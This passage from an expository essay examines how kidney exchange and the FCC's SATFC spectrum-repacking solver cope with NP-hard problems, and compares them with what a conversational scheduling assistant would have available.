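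Future runs could still be slow, because solving times vary between instances and are hard to predict. Barkel and colleagues tested 49 methods on 4,320 artificial instances modelled on UK data. The tests used more than ten years of processor time, averaging about 25 minutes per run. Real pools may be easier because medical compatibility has structure. *Small Representations of Big Kidney Exchange Graphs* (2016) shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time in a model where patients and donors fall into a limited number of types.

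The computer also doesn't have to settle whose interests come first. Spain's programme, for example, maximizes the number of transplants, then the number of separate exchanges, then the backup options in case a transplant falls through, and finally a weighted score. Officials fixed this order in advance, so the computer doesn't have to find an equilibrium.

### Finding channels for television stations

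In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies for wireless internet. The auction offered each station a price for going off the air and lowered it step by step. A station that refused could keep broadcasting, possibly on another channel. Before lowering a station's price, the software had to check whether the station would fit on the remaining channels with all those that had already refused. If the station didn't fit, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought its rights.

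*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes SATFC, the program that made these checks. Nearby stations can't share a channel, so each check is a version of graph colouring, an NP-complete problem. The full data covered 2,990 US and Canadian stations and about 2.6 million interference constraints. An auction could need tens of thousands of checks, one after another, with about a minute for each.

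SATFC turns each check into a logic problem and runs eight solvers on it in parallel. Its developers used a computer to choose the solvers and their settings from a design space with 191 parameters, based on problems from simulated auctions. SATFC also starts from the channels it has already found for the other stations and reuses stored answers. For example, if a stored answer shows that a set of stations fits, SATFC can use it for any smaller set within that one.

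Most checks were trivial, because the new station fitted without moving any other. Newman and colleagues tested SATFC on 10,000 that were not:

| Method | Solved within a minute |
|---|---|
| Two leading integer-programming solvers | Less than half each |
| Best standard logic solver | 79.96% |
| Twenty standard logic solvers in parallel | 81.58% |
| SATFC | 96.03% |

When a check ran out of time, the auction treated the station as not fitting. This was safe but expensive, because the price stopped falling too early. The real bids were still secret, so the effect was measured in simulations of the whole country. SATFC solved 99.9% of all checks, including the trivial ones. A method that could solve only the trivial ones solved 98.0%, but its auctions cost about 3.6 times as much, a difference of 5.1 billion dollars. A method can therefore have a high overall success rate and still fail on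 the few decisions that matter most.

The auction didn't try to find the best set of stations to buy. VCG payments would have required that, and Newman and colleagues couldn't compute them for the whole country even with several days of computing. They could for 218 stations around New York, where the auction with SATFC lost about 5% more broadcasting value than the best solution but paid stations 24% less than VCG would have. The simpler format also made honest bidding easy. Milgrom and Segal's *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* shows that in this kind of auction, a bidder selling one thing has an obviously best strategy, which is to stay in until the price falls below what that thing is worth to them.

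### What an assistant in conversation would have

| What helped | Courses | Kidneys | Television stations | Assistant in open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed format for reports | Ratings of courses and pairs | Medical compatibility | Accepting or refusing a price | No, unless it turns messages into a form |
| Knowing what instances look like | Real preferences from earlier semesters | Data from earlier matching runs | A fixed map of interference and simulated auctions | Only after it has served similar groups |
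| Tolerance for small errors | A few empty places | Little, since a missed transplant matters | Yes, but errors cost money | Often, for timetables |
| Time to compute | Two days at first | The time between matching runs | Years of processor time beforehand, then a minute per check | Seconds for a reply, a night for a weekly plan |

Wharton's fixed format lets the computer find a student's best schedule very quickly, though the worst-case hardness remains. An assistant that reads free text must first turn Ana's messages into something like ratings, and it may get them wrong. It could show her the plans in the order her ratings imply, as Wharton does, and ask whether that order looks right.

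Advance knowledge of the instances is harder to replace. SATFC's developers could tune the solver on simulated auctions because they already knew the interference map. A company that tunes its assistant on invented offices has no such map, and real offices may have different problems from the invented ones. Still, a problem as small as Ana and Ben's may not need a specially tuned solver.

The three systems also spare their users a difficulty that Ana and Ben face, which is having to act on private information while a plan is under way. In each system, a central computer collects the reports and makes the decision. The successes therefore concern NP-hard or PPAD-complete problems and are not evidence about NEXP-hard team planning.

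### Designs that nobody deployed

Field records have a selection effect, because organizations don't deploy rules they can't compute. If designers considered 100 rules and could compute only ten of them, the record would contain ten successes and no failures, with no sign of whether the other 90 were slightly too slow to compute or far too slow. The three cases show that worst-case hardness doesn't always prevent a system from working, but not how often it does prevent this.

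The designers of the FCC's spectrum auction also shaped the problems so that their computers could solve them. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* notes that without advanced methods for NP-complete problems, the FCC would have had to use a different auction format. In *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017) explain that the designers had to decide what rights broadcasters held, what the auction would trade, and some of the goals for judging it. An assistant's designer has less control, because in open conversation the users decide what to ask for.
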